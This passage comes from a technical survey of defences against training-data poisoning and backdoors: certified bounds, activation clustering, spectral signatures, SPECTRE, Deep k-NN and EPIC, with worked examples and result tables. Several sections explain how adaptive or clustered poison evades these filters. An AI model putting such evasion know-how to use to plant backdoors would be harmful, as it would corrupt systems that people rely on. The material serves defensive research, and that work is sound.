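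2. A loss is never negative, so the clean loss can't exceed the clean and poisoned losses added together.
3. The defender's training run makes that total as small as possible. This step treats the defender as keeping all the clean data, which is reasonable only if the filter removes no clean samples that matter much.
4. For any fixed model, the attacker can do no worse than put all the poison at the permitted location with the highest loss. This gives the second term.

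Since a misclassified sample has a hinge loss of at least 1, an upper bound on the average loss is also an upper bound on the error rate. The search for the minimum also produces a candidate attack from the high-loss locations it finds. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is close to the most damage an attack could do.

The formula also shows why the same filter can protect one dataset and not another. The bound is low only if some classifier fits the clean data well and also has a low loss everywhere the filter admits samples. In the small example, a sphere filter with a radius of 1 admits samples labelled +1 only where the clean classifier already gives the right answer by a comfortable margin. Both terms of the bound are then zero, so no attack can do harm. With a radius of 3, the two permitted regions overlap, and the best bound at $\alpha=0.3$ is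 0.58, which would allow more than half the predictions to be wrong.

The sphere filter needs a larger radius when samples have many features. Suppose the two centres stay 4 apart, but each sample gains 10,000 irrelevant features with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean sample now lies about 100 from its centre, so the sphere must have a radius of about 100 to admit it. A clean sample's distance is spread over thousands of features, but an attacker can place a poisoned sample that far away in a single harmful direction. The slab filter limits distance only along the direction between the centres, so the attacker can still use the others.

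Dogfish is a set of dog and fish pictures, each of which a pretrained network has converted into 2,048 numbers. The IMDB data consists of reviews labelled positive or negative and described by the words they contain. Amounts of poison are given as ratios to the clean data, so 30% means that poison makes up 23% of the combined data.

| Dataset | Clean samples | Features | True class centres known | Centres computed from poisoned data |
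|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 30% poison: error certified below 7%, at most 4% in tests | 30% poison: error rises from 1% to 40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% poison: error certified below 10%, at most 4% in tests | 30% poison: error rises from 1% to 22% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% poison: error rises from 12% to 23% | Not tested |

The digits form two well-separated groups. The average positive and negative reviews differ little compared with the spread of the reviews around them, and most of the 89,527 words are irrelevant to the distinction. On the two image datasets, the training loss under the candidate attack almost exactly matched the bound. On text, the loss was far from the bound, partly because word features must be whole numbers, so the bound is less informative for text.

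The last column of the table matters most in practice, because a real defender doesn't know the true class centres. With enough poison, an attacker can move a class centre and so rotate the line between the centres. The slab filter measures distance along that line, so it then accepts samples it would otherwise have rejected. With at most 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets.

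Computing the certificate requires the clean data, so a defender can use it to choose a filter in advance but not to show that a model trained on suspect data is safe. The certificate also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. It bounds only the average error, so a targeted attack could still succeed.

### Attacks built to pass the filters

The same three researchers then tested all five filters against attacks designed to pass them. They allowed the attacker 3% poison and full knowledge of the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. The defender fitted each filter to the contaminated data, removed 5% of each class and trained a support vector machine on the rest. Because the attacker wouldn't know which filter the defender would use, Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error against all five.

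Test error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam-recognition task and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The attacker added about 124 emails to Enron's 4,137 clean ones. Each filter removed 5% of the combined set, about 213 emails, but most of these were evidently clean. The attacks did less damage on the image data. One raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had no appreciable effect on the 1s and 7s, in line with the earlier certificates.

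Much of the failure occurs because poisoned samples can make one another harder to detect. A sample far from all the clean data still has close neighbours if other poisoned samples lie beside it. Several similar poisoned samples also pull the reconstruction directions towards themselves and have more influence on the classifier's fit, which lowers their loss. The same effect, called masking, hid pairs of bad points in regression.

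Adding two more copies of the sample at (4,4) to the small example shows the effect. The table gives the scores after the defender refits the filters to all eleven samples.

| Filter | Each sample at (4,4), alone | Each sample at (4,4), with two copies | Highest clean score, with the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 4 | 2.29 | 2.71 |
| Reconstruction | 4 | 1.64 | 2.77 |
| Neighbour | 4.12 | 0 | 1.41 |

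The first column uses filters fitted to the clean data alone. After refitting, every filter in the table ranks at least one clean sample as more suspicious than the three at (4,4). Three poisoned samples out of eleven is a higher rate than is realistic, so the example exaggerates how far a class centre would move. It does not exaggerate the collapse of the neighbour score, which takes only slightly more than $k$ samples close together, however large the dataset.

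Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poison need not weaken it. For a two-class support vector machine and a fixed convex permitted region, an attacker can achieve anything that a varied set of poisoned samples could by repeating just two distinct samples, one per class, in a set of the same size. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, since near-copies serve the same purpose.

Poisoned samples also shift the limits of filters fitted on contaminated data, but this mattered less at 3% poison than the results for 30% might suggest. Attacks that ignored the shift in the sphere and slab filters did almost as much damage to the Enron classifier as attacks that exploited it. Those two filters failed mainly because a dataset with thousands of word features leaves a lot of room for poisoned samples within their limits. Fitting the filters on a trusted set would prevent the shift, but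 attackers could still place poisoned samples within the limits.

The sphere filter was essential because without it the attacker could use arbitrarily extreme values. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset in one set of tests, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. Removing the neighbour and reconstruction filters would not have affected the attacks.

With the sphere filter, a stronger penalty on large weights generally made results worse, even though it limits the effect of any one sample. A more heavily penalised classifier can't fit a small group of poisoned samples without also losing accuracy on the clean ones.

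### What simple filters still stop

The best argument for using the filters anyway is that they stopped every existing attack Koh and colleagues tried. An earlier version of their own strongest attack was not designed to evade the loss filter, which held the Enron error to 10%. Attacks that flipped labels without changing features were also much weaker. The attacker had to control the features and plan around the filters to do serious damage.

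Planning an attack around these filters requires knowledge that many attackers lack. When the defender used a different loss function than the attacker assumed, or stopped training after one pass through the data, the loss filter removed much of the damage, although the attacks still worked against the other four filters. The poisoned emails were also lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical message, so a human reader could find them suspicious. Computing time was not an obstacle, since the fastest attack raised the error on the Enron data to 17% in 27 seconds.

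Beta Poisoning, an attack published in 2021, shows how well a simple distance filter can work when nobody has designed the poison to pass it. The attack blends real samples of one class and gives the blends the label of the other class, so that no straight boundary can separate the two. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that the blends lie very close to one another and near the centre of the class they imitate. They built four filters on that observation:

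- The proximity filter flags samples whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually small. The neighbours it uses are the closest tenth of the dataset.
- The mean-distance filter flags samples that lie too close to the centre of the opposite class.
- The clustering filter uses the same distance, but groups the values automatically instead of applying a fixed threshold.
- The class-comparison filter takes a vote among a sample's nearest neighbours, then among twice as many, and flags the sample if the winning label changes.

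The usual neighbour score treats a large distance as suspicious. The proximity filter instead treats a small distance as suspicious, so it detects tight clusters of poisoned samples that the usual score misses.

With 20% poison, the proximity and mean-distance filters caught every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones, on both handwritten 4s and 6s and CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and ships. The clustering filter made no errors on the digits, but about 5% of the pictures it flagged were clean. The class-comparison filter caught all the poison in the digits but also flagged about a fifth of the clean samples, many of them in sparse regions where the vote changes easily. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a more varied image collection, the proximity filter caught 96.6% of the poison and flagged no clean samples.

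These scores are best-case results because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which samples are poisoned. The proximity filter worked perfectly with a threshold between 3 and 5, but missed poison below that range and flagged clean samples above it. The mean-distance and clustering filters also require knowing which class the attack imitates. A defender facing an unknown attack would know neither, and could not tell in advance whether to distrust samples that are too far from their neighbours or too close. The researchers did not test an adaptive attack, which could spread out the poisoned samples but make them somewhat less effective.

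## Filters that examine a trained network's internal representations

Filters that measure distances between raw samples work poorly when there are thousands of features. A neural network trained on the poisoned data provides better features. Each inner layer turns an input into a vector of numbers, called a representation, and training shapes those numbers to predict the label. If a backdoor trigger predicts the label well, it leaves a strong signal in the representations. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all search for that signal.

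### Why poisoned samples separate inside the network

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in some pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". These pictures don't stand out much from the real deer pictures when compared pixel by pixel, because deer pictures already vary greatly. But the network can't learn the false label from wheels or windscreens, because thousands of other pictures with wheels are labelled "truck". In the altered pictures, only the changed pixel predicts "deer", so training strengthens the network's response to it.

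Two early papers compared detecting poisoned samples from raw images with detecting them from the network's representations. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* reports that the signal in the pixels was too weak for its score to work, even without the random flips and shifts that move a trigger around during training. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used clustering to separate poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones. With 10% poison in every class, clustering the pixels put 58.6% of the images in the right group, while clustering the representations put 99.97% there.

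### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the outputs of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the samples by label, and use independent component analysis to reduce each representation to ten numbers.
4. Split each group in two with k-means, which places two centres so that samples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
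5. Decide whether either cluster is poison. If so, remove it and retrain, or correct its labels and continue training.

K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the method depends heavily on step 5. Chen and colleagues propose three rules:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the cluster, and use it to classify the samples left out. If more of them receive some other single label than receive their own, treat the cluster as poison.
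- **Size.** Flag a cluster that makes up a smaller share of the class than the most an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.
- **Silhouette score.** Measure how well separated the two clusters are, and flag the smaller one if the score exceeds a threshold of about 0.10 to 0.15.

The researchers tested the method on the digits, on traffic signs with a sticker as the trigger, and on film reviews ending in a planted signature. Clustering separated the poison perfectly on the signs and reviews. The conditions favored the method, because poison made up 10% to 33% of a class. On the signs, the researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% or less.

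Reclassification was the most reliable rule. The ratio of samples given their own label to samples given the most common other label was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. However, this rule requires training another network. The size rule is faster, but some clean classes split 70/30, so a defender who allowed for 33% poison would flag clean samples. Silhouette scores also overlapped between clean and poisoned classes, and a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with 30% poison and with none.

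Chen and colleagues repaired the digit classifier by correcting the labels of the samples they had flagged and continuing training. With 33% poison, the combined error on clean and poisoned test images fell from 31–35%, depending on the class, to at most 1.6%. They didn't report attack success separately, but a backdoor that still worked often would probably have produced a higher error.

### Spectral signatures

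The spectral-signatures filter also starts with a network trained on the suspect data, but it gives each sample a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let $h_i$ be the representation of sample $i$, taken from one of the network's later layers, and $\bar h$ the average over all samples with the same label. The filter finds the direction $v$ along which these representations vary most, and calculates

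$$\tau_i=\bigl((h_i-\bar h)^\top v\bigr)^2$$

This score is the same as SEVER's, except that it uses representations instead of gradients. The filter removes the highest-scoring samples from every class. The number removed per class is 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples. It then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining samples.

The score works only if $v$ points towards the poison, which depends on how much the poison adds to the variance. Let ε be the poisoned share of one class, and let the poisoned representations lie a distance $d$ from the clean ones on average. The overall average then moves by $\varepsilon d$. Clean samples lie $\varepsilon d$ from it on one side and poisoned samples $(1-\varepsilon)d$ on the other, so the variance along the shift grows by

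$$(1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon d)^2+\varepsilon\bigl((1-\varepsilon)d\bigr)^2=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$$

Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 along the shift, $d=5$, and the clean samples have a variance of 1.5 in some other, natural direction, such as from dark pictures to bright ones.

| Poisoned share of the class | Variance added by the poison | Total along the shift | Direction the filter finds |
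|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.19 | 2.19 | The poison |
| 2% | 0.49 | 1.49 | The natural variation, narrowly |
| 0.5% | 0.12 | 1.12 | The natural variation |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the filter ranks samples by brightness and finds poisoned ones only by chance. Each poisoned sample still lies about five standard deviations from the clean average, so a defender who knew which direction to measure along could easily spot it.

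K-means has a similar weakness. Separating the poison reduces the average squared distance to the centres by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$, while cutting bell-shaped natural variation in half reduces it by about 0.64 times the variance, a reduction of 0.95 here. Below a poisoned share of about 4%, the natural split gives the larger reduction, so k-means run directly on this data tends to divide the class along the natural direction.

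*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* proves that the score works if $d^2\ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 1.5, so $d$ must be at least 13 at 5% poison and 42 at 0.5%. The condition is stricter than necessary because the constants in the proof aren't optimized. If an attack uses a hundredth as many poisoned samples, the guarantee applies only if it shifts them ten times as far.

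The experiments added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 clean images per class. The poisoning rates given in the paper, 5% and 10%, are relative to that class's clean images; the poisoned images make up about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set. In one test, adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value, a measure of the spread along $v$, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

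In the main results, the attacks succeeded between 74.2% and 99.9% of the time without a filter. The filter missed at most 57 of 250 poisoned images and at most 7 of 500. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake. Even with 57 missed images, the success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the clean network.

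### How SPECTRE finds a weaker signal

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that poison in real representations often lies in a direction where clean samples vary little, so larger natural variation hides it. They rescale the data so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction, which is called whitening. In the example, this reduces the variance in the natural direction from 1.5 to 1, and the poison at 0.5% barely stands out, at 1.12.

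Whitening helps more when the clean variance along the shift is small. If that variance is 0.25, a distance of 5 is ten standard deviations, and after whitening the poison adds 0.50 to the variance along the shift instead of 0.12.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean samples (the variance of each feature and the correlations between features), but the defender has only the mixed data. Whitening with the covariance of the mixed data would scale the variance in every direction to 1, including the poisoned one, and erase the signal. SPECTRE instead makes a robust estimate of the clean covariance. It looks for combinations of features with more extreme values than bell-shaped clean data would produce, sets aside the samples responsible, and repeats the estimate until it finds no such excess.

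The full procedure is:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, and collect the representations of the class under attack.
2. Reduce them to their $k$ main directions.
3. Estimate the clean average $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ robustly.
4. Whiten every sample: $\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu)$.
5. Score the whitened samples, remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples, and retrain.

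Step 2 is necessary because a robust estimate needs far more samples as the number of dimensions grows. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 clean images per class, while these representations have 4,096 dimensions. No single $k$ worked in every test. With $k=20$, the filter found none of the poison in one test, and with $k=100$ it found only 4% in the worst case. SPECTRE therefore tries many values of $k$ and keeps the one that makes the samples look most unusual after whitening. With this rule, it found at least 87.1% of the poison in every one of these tests.

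The defender doesn't know which class is under attack either, so SPECTRE runs the same search on every class and picks the one with the strongest signal. It picked the right class for every attack with a success rate above one third.

The score in step 5 adapts a method from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which penalises samples that create unusually large variance in any direction:

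$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{a(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened samples, and $a$ sets how strongly the score favours the directions with the most variance. At $a=0$ the score weights all directions equally, and at very large $a$ it uses only the top one. Hayase and colleagues set $a$ to 4 because both extremes can fail. In one test, using only the top direction missed 118 of 500 poisoned images, while $a=4$ missed none. In another, equal weighting missed 22 of 62, while $a=4$ missed five.

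The main comparison used CIFAR-10 truck images labelled "deer", with one changed pixel as the trigger. In the last row of the table, the trigger pixel varies between poisoned images, which spreads the signal over several directions. Each filter's column gives the number of poisoned images caught, then the attack success rate after retraining.

| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Attack success, no filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
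|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 94.2% | 471; 0.4% | 375; 82.0% | 500; 0.0% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 89.4% | 103; 88.0% | 54; 90.4% | 249; 0.1% |
| 125 | 0.25% | 62.7% | 0; 83.4% | 11; 84.2% | 122; 0.0% |
| 62 | 0.12% | 33.1% | 0; 51.9% | 2; 29.7% | 59; 0.0% |
| 500, three triggers | 1% | 99.0% | 147; 97.0% | 204; 96.3% | 486; 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral-signatures filter removed only clean deer images, and the attack became more successful. With 250 poisoned images, it missed 147 here, compared with 57 in the worst of the main 2018 results, so its performance at the same poison rate varies considerably with the trigger and the classes.

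The comparison applies activation clustering in an unusual way. The researchers supplied the method with the identity of the cluster containing the larger share of poison, then removed a fixed number of samples from that cluster at random. Knowing the cluster helps the method, but this way of removing samples can miss poison that the method had separated correctly.

SPECTRE catches far fewer poisoned images without its robust estimate. The full filter caught 248 of 250 poisoned images that had a faint wave pattern as the trigger. It caught 105 with ordinary whitening and 2 with no whitening. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) supports this with a theoretical example in which filtering doesn't reduce the share of poison at all unless the covariance estimate is robust.

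SPECTRE failed for some pairs of classes. When the poisoned images were dogs labelled "cat", with three triggers, it detected only one of the 125 poisoned images. After retraining, the attack succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% without a filter. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean representations before the layer they examined.

### The cost of assuming the wrong amount of poison

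SPECTRE and the spectral-signatures filter, like TRIM, require the defender to assume a number of poisoned samples. A defender who assumes 250 poisoned images will remove 375 images from the class under attack. If the class actually contains 500 poisoned images, at least 125 remain, and 125 were enough for the single-pixel attack to succeed 62.7% of the time.

Overestimating the number of poisoned images makes the spectral-signatures filter discard more clean data than SPECTRE does. If the assumed number is 500, spectral signatures removes 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 15% of the training set, even if none are poisoned. SPECTRE would remove only 750 images in total because it filters a single class, but it would miss poison in any other class.

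### Clean classes with natural subgroups

A class can contain distinct groups without being poisoned. If 20% of a clean class lies at a distance of 4 from the rest, the subgroup adds 2.56 to the variance, more than twice as much as the 5% poison in the earlier example. The spectral-signatures filter would then remove members of the subgroup first. This is a practical form of the problem of telling backdoors from natural features, which Khaddaj and colleagues raise.

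Both 2018 papers tested for this by merging classes. Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and poisoned it with images of cars, and its filter caught all the poisoned images.

Chen and colleagues think this works because a network that gives 7s, 8s and 9s the same label doesn't need to learn the differences between them. It does need to distinguish a 4 from a 7, and a poisoned 4 still resembles other 4s. The explanation is plausible, but a network might still distinguish some natural subgroups.

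Later tests on clean data found more false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calculated silhouette scores for many sets of images, using backdoors that arise in ordinary training. Many clean sets scored as high as sets containing backdoor samples, and some scored higher.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran activation clustering on clean CIFAR-10 data with five networks that differed only in their random starting point. The method flagged no images with three of the networks, but about 1,700 and 1,500 of the 50,000 images with the other two. Tamang could not explain the difference but suggested near-duplicate images or visual subgroups as possible causes.

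### Poison whose representations stay mixed

Attackers have found ways to keep poisoned and clean representations close together, although Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way to get round activation clustering. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on such an attack, with 100 poisoned images among 800. The filter was given the attacked class and could flag about 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and about half of them for one pair.

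*Checkerboard* (2026) poisons training data by adding a faint pattern to correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, the spectral signatures filter caught none of the poisoned images and flagged 15% of the clean ones. Whitening the representations can amplify a weak signal, but no score based on representations can separate poisoned images from clean ones if the two groups overlap in every direction.

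### Re-evaluations from 2026

The figures from 2018 and 2021 show that the methods can work, mostly against simple triggers, but newer tests better indicate their reliability. Tamang's study tested both 2018 methods with a small bright square as the trigger. It evaluated the spectral score by the chance that a random poisoned sample ranks above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

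| Dataset | Poison rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success, no filter | Spectral ranking | Poison caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% |

Clustering caught nothing in the third row, probably because Tamang's version never flags a cluster larger than 35% of its class. Without that limit, it would flag part of every clean class. Combining the two filters' scores didn't help here because neither contained a useful signal.

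Tamang lists the spectral score's failure as unexplained, but the variance arithmetic suggests a reason. Poisoned samples lie $(1-\varepsilon)d$ from the average and clean ones $\varepsilon d$. At 9% poison, these distances are $0.91d$ and $0.09d$. At 50%, both are $0.5d$, so the score can't separate the groups even though the direction is easy to find. The filter can therefore fail when a class contains too much poison as well as too little. Tamang used a small network trained for only ten passes through the data and left SPECTRE for future work.

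*SCR* (2026) includes SPECTRE in a comparison across many attacks. SPECTRE caught 85.95% of the poison on average on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 3.09%, but only 66.13% on CIFAR-100, with a false alarm rate of 0.29%. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so when an attack adds poison equal to 1% of the training set to a single class, half of that class is poisoned. SPECTRE's robust estimate needs a clean majority, which may explain why it caught only 50.8% of the poison from one attack at that rate. It caught all of the poison from another attack at 0.1%.

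In several of these tests, SPECTRE flagged almost exactly as many samples as were poisoned, which suggests that it was run with the true poison rate. The paper also proposes a competing filter and reports that it catches over 99% of poisoned samples on both datasets, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

Results outside image classification can be much worse. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested the two 2018 methods on a system that recognises spoken commands. Activation clustering removed 4.23% of the poison and 24.39% of the clean recordings. Spectral signatures removed 70.27% of the poison, but also 43.29% of the clean recordings. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after either filter.

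## Filters against attacks on chosen test inputs

In a targeted clean-label attack, the attacker picks one test input, called the target, and slightly alters some correctly labelled training images so that the trained model misclassifies the target. This gives a filter much less to look for than a simple backdoor attack, in which the poisoned samples share a trigger.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. To get one particular bag through, an attacker makes small changes to a few training pictures. A person who checks the whole training set sees nothing wrong. The trained system does well on its test pictures and works normally until it sees the attacker's bag, which it lets through.

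Most of the usual checks fail against these attacks. The labels are correct, so a search for wrong labels finds nothing. The changes are hard to see, because researchers typically let the attacker shift each pixel by at most 8 or 16 of its 255 brightness levels. In an earlier study cited in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content and correct labels. Accuracy doesn't reveal the attack either, since it fell by only about 0.1 percentage points when Geiping and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10.

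Until the model makes its mistake, the defender also doesn't know the target, which need not resemble anything in the training set.

### Two ways to change one prediction

An attacker who wants the model to call one particular aeroplane a frog can poison pictures of frogs so that their representations lie near the aeroplane's. A feature collision attack moves each poisoned picture's representation towards the aeroplane's, while convex polytope and bullseye polytope attacks surround the aeroplane's representation with those of the poisoned pictures. A classifier that learns to label the poisoned pictures "frog" will usually give the nearby aeroplane the same label.

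The attack works best in transfer learning, where the defender takes a pretrained network, freezes its inner layers and trains only a new final layer. The representations the attacker chose then stay fixed during training. If the defender trains the whole network from scratch, the representations shift and the attack usually fails.

The other approach, gradient matching, imitates the target's effect on training. If the attacker could add the aeroplane to the training set with the label "frog", its gradient would push the model towards the desired mistake. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can alter $p$ frog pictures so that their average gradient points in roughly the same direction:

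$$\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_t,y_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

Here $x_i$ is a poisoned picture with its correct label $y_i$, $x_t$ is the target and $y_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the label the attacker wants the target to receive. Geiping and colleagues compared the approaches on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. On a standard 18-layer network, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, bullseye polytope 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%.

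A filter can look for frog images that lie among aeroplane images in representation space, but gradient matching doesn't require the poisoned frog images to move there.

### Deep k-NN

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter for the first kind of attack:

1. Run every training sample through a network and record its representation at the last inner layer.
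2. Find each sample's $k$ nearest neighbours among these representations.
3. Remove the sample if its label isn't the most common one among its neighbours.

The label-correcting vote that Paudice and colleagues used against flipped labels is similar, but it compares raw features and keeps the sample.

The result of the vote depends on $k$. Suppose five poisoned frogs surround the target in a region full of aeroplanes. With $k=4$, the nearest neighbours of each poisoned frog may be the other four, and the filter keeps them all. With $k=10$, at most four of the ten neighbours can be poisoned, so the aeroplanes win the vote if they make up the rest. Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ of more than twice the number of poisoned samples, so the defender needs only an upper limit on that number. The poisoned samples could still be the largest group if the other neighbours belonged to several classes,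 but Peri and colleagues found that a neighbourhood usually contains only two classes.

The tests covered 16 sets of 50 feature collision images, with $k=5{,}000$, and 102 sets of five convex polytope images, with $k=50$. In the convex polytope tests, the defender trained a final layer on only 500 images.

| Filter | Feature collision: poison removed | Clean images removed | Convex polytope: poison removed | Clean images removed |
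|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

Deep k-NN filtering stopped every attack in these tests, all of which had succeeded without a filter. It also removed about 300 clean images, 0.6% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or six for each poisoned one. The test conditions favoured the filter, because its representations came from networks trained on clean data. A defender without such a network would have to take representations from one that may have been trained on poisoned images.

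Further tests of the convex polytope attack show how to choose $k$. Each class had 50 images, and protection approached its best level at $k=10$, twice the number of poisoned images. Above $k=50$, the attack failed on all eight types of network. Accuracy fell slightly above $k=100$ and sharply above $k=200$. A neighbourhood much larger than a class must include many samples from other classes, and their votes cause the filter to remove clean data. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of the largest class.

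If the target belongs to a small class, there may be too few clean samples around it to outnumber the poison. The filter's protection weakened when the target's class had less than 70% as many images as the other classes, but copying that class's images until it matched the others in size restored nearly complete protection. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may do worse against attacks that don't gather poison around the target.

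### Gradient matching and outlier filters

Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 4% of the training set poisoned. They averaged the results over six runs and compared them with those from random removal.

| Images removed | Filter: poisoned | Filter: clean | Random: poisoned | Random: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 252 | 200 | 300 |
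| 1,000 | 467 | 533 | 400 | 600 |

The random figures imply that 40% of the images under examination were poisoned. That would be the share if the filter searched only the attacked class, where 2,000 of the 5,000 images are poisoned. In that case, the smaller cut removes 12% of the poisoned images and 8% of the clean ones, and the larger cut removes 23% and 18%. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the poisoned images are distributed much like clean ones, so filters of this kind do little better than guessing.

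A class that is 40% poisoned is a hard test for any filter that measures distance from the class average, as Tamang's results for the spectral score showed. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman later tested filters with only 1% of the training set poisoned, or a tenth of the class. Deep k-NN still did little, reducing the success rate of gradient matching from 25% to 21% in a short training run. Spectral signatures did better, reducing it from 45% to 10% in a run of normal length. The representations can therefore still help separate poisoned samples from clean ones, at least at this lower poison rate.

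### EPIC and isolated gradients

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), which reports those tests, proposes a filter called EPIC that searches the gradients instead. It relies on the finding that many poisoned images contribute nothing to an attack. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of poisoned images to find the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. In training from scratch, this subset contained only 8% of the images poisoned by gradient matching. In transfer learning, where the attack has far fewer numbers to match, it contained about 90% of the images poisoned by bullseye polytope.

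These effective images become isolated early in training. Each starts from a different picture, and its gradient moves away from its own class towards the target's. Along the way, it resembles neither the clean images nor the other effective ones. The ineffective images never get close to the target's gradient and stay in large groups within their class. Removing the samples with the highest loss or lowest confidence worked poorly because it discarded more clean data and missed much of the effective poison.

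EPIC looks for isolated samples while the model trains:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 passes through the data.
2. In each class, choose a set of samples, called medoids, that keeps the total distance from every sample's gradient to that of its nearest medoid as small as possible.
3. Assign each sample to its nearest medoid, and drop every medoid that has only itself in its group.
4. Continue training on the remaining data, and repeat steps 2 and 3 every few passes.

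To save time, EPIC compares only the part of the gradient at the input to the last layer and picks the medoids one by one instead of searching for the best possible set.

As a one-dimensional example of step 3, suppose six samples have gradients 10, 11, 12, 50, 51 and 90. With three medoids, the best choice is 11, either 50 or 51, and 90. Only the sample at 90 is alone in its group, so EPIC drops it. A fourth medoid would split one of the other groups and leave at least one more sample alone. Choosing more medoids therefore removes more clean data. If a seventh sample had gradient 91, it would share a medoid with the one at 90, and EPIC would keep both when using three medoids.

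The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The second row is a backdoor attack that also uses gradient matching.

| Attack | Training | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, EPIC | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor) | From scratch | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| Bullseye polytope | Final layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
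| Feature collision | Final layer only | 40% | 0% | 94.68% | 94.81% |
| Bullseye polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 92.24% | 92.38% |

When a model is trained from scratch, this protection lowers its accuracy. When EPIC chose 10% of the data as medoids, gradient matching succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.50%. With 30%, attack success fell to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.05%. Spectral signatures left attack success at 10%, with an accuracy of 92.99%. Compared with that defense, EPIC's mildest setting, 10%, reduced attack success by about three quarters and accuracy by about half a percentage point.

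EPIC added about half an hour to a 78-minute training run, whereas deep k-NN lengthened a 15-minute run to nearly two and a half hours. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the training loss when EPIC drops samples, but this doesn't guarantee that EPIC removes the poison.

### A filter for transfer learning

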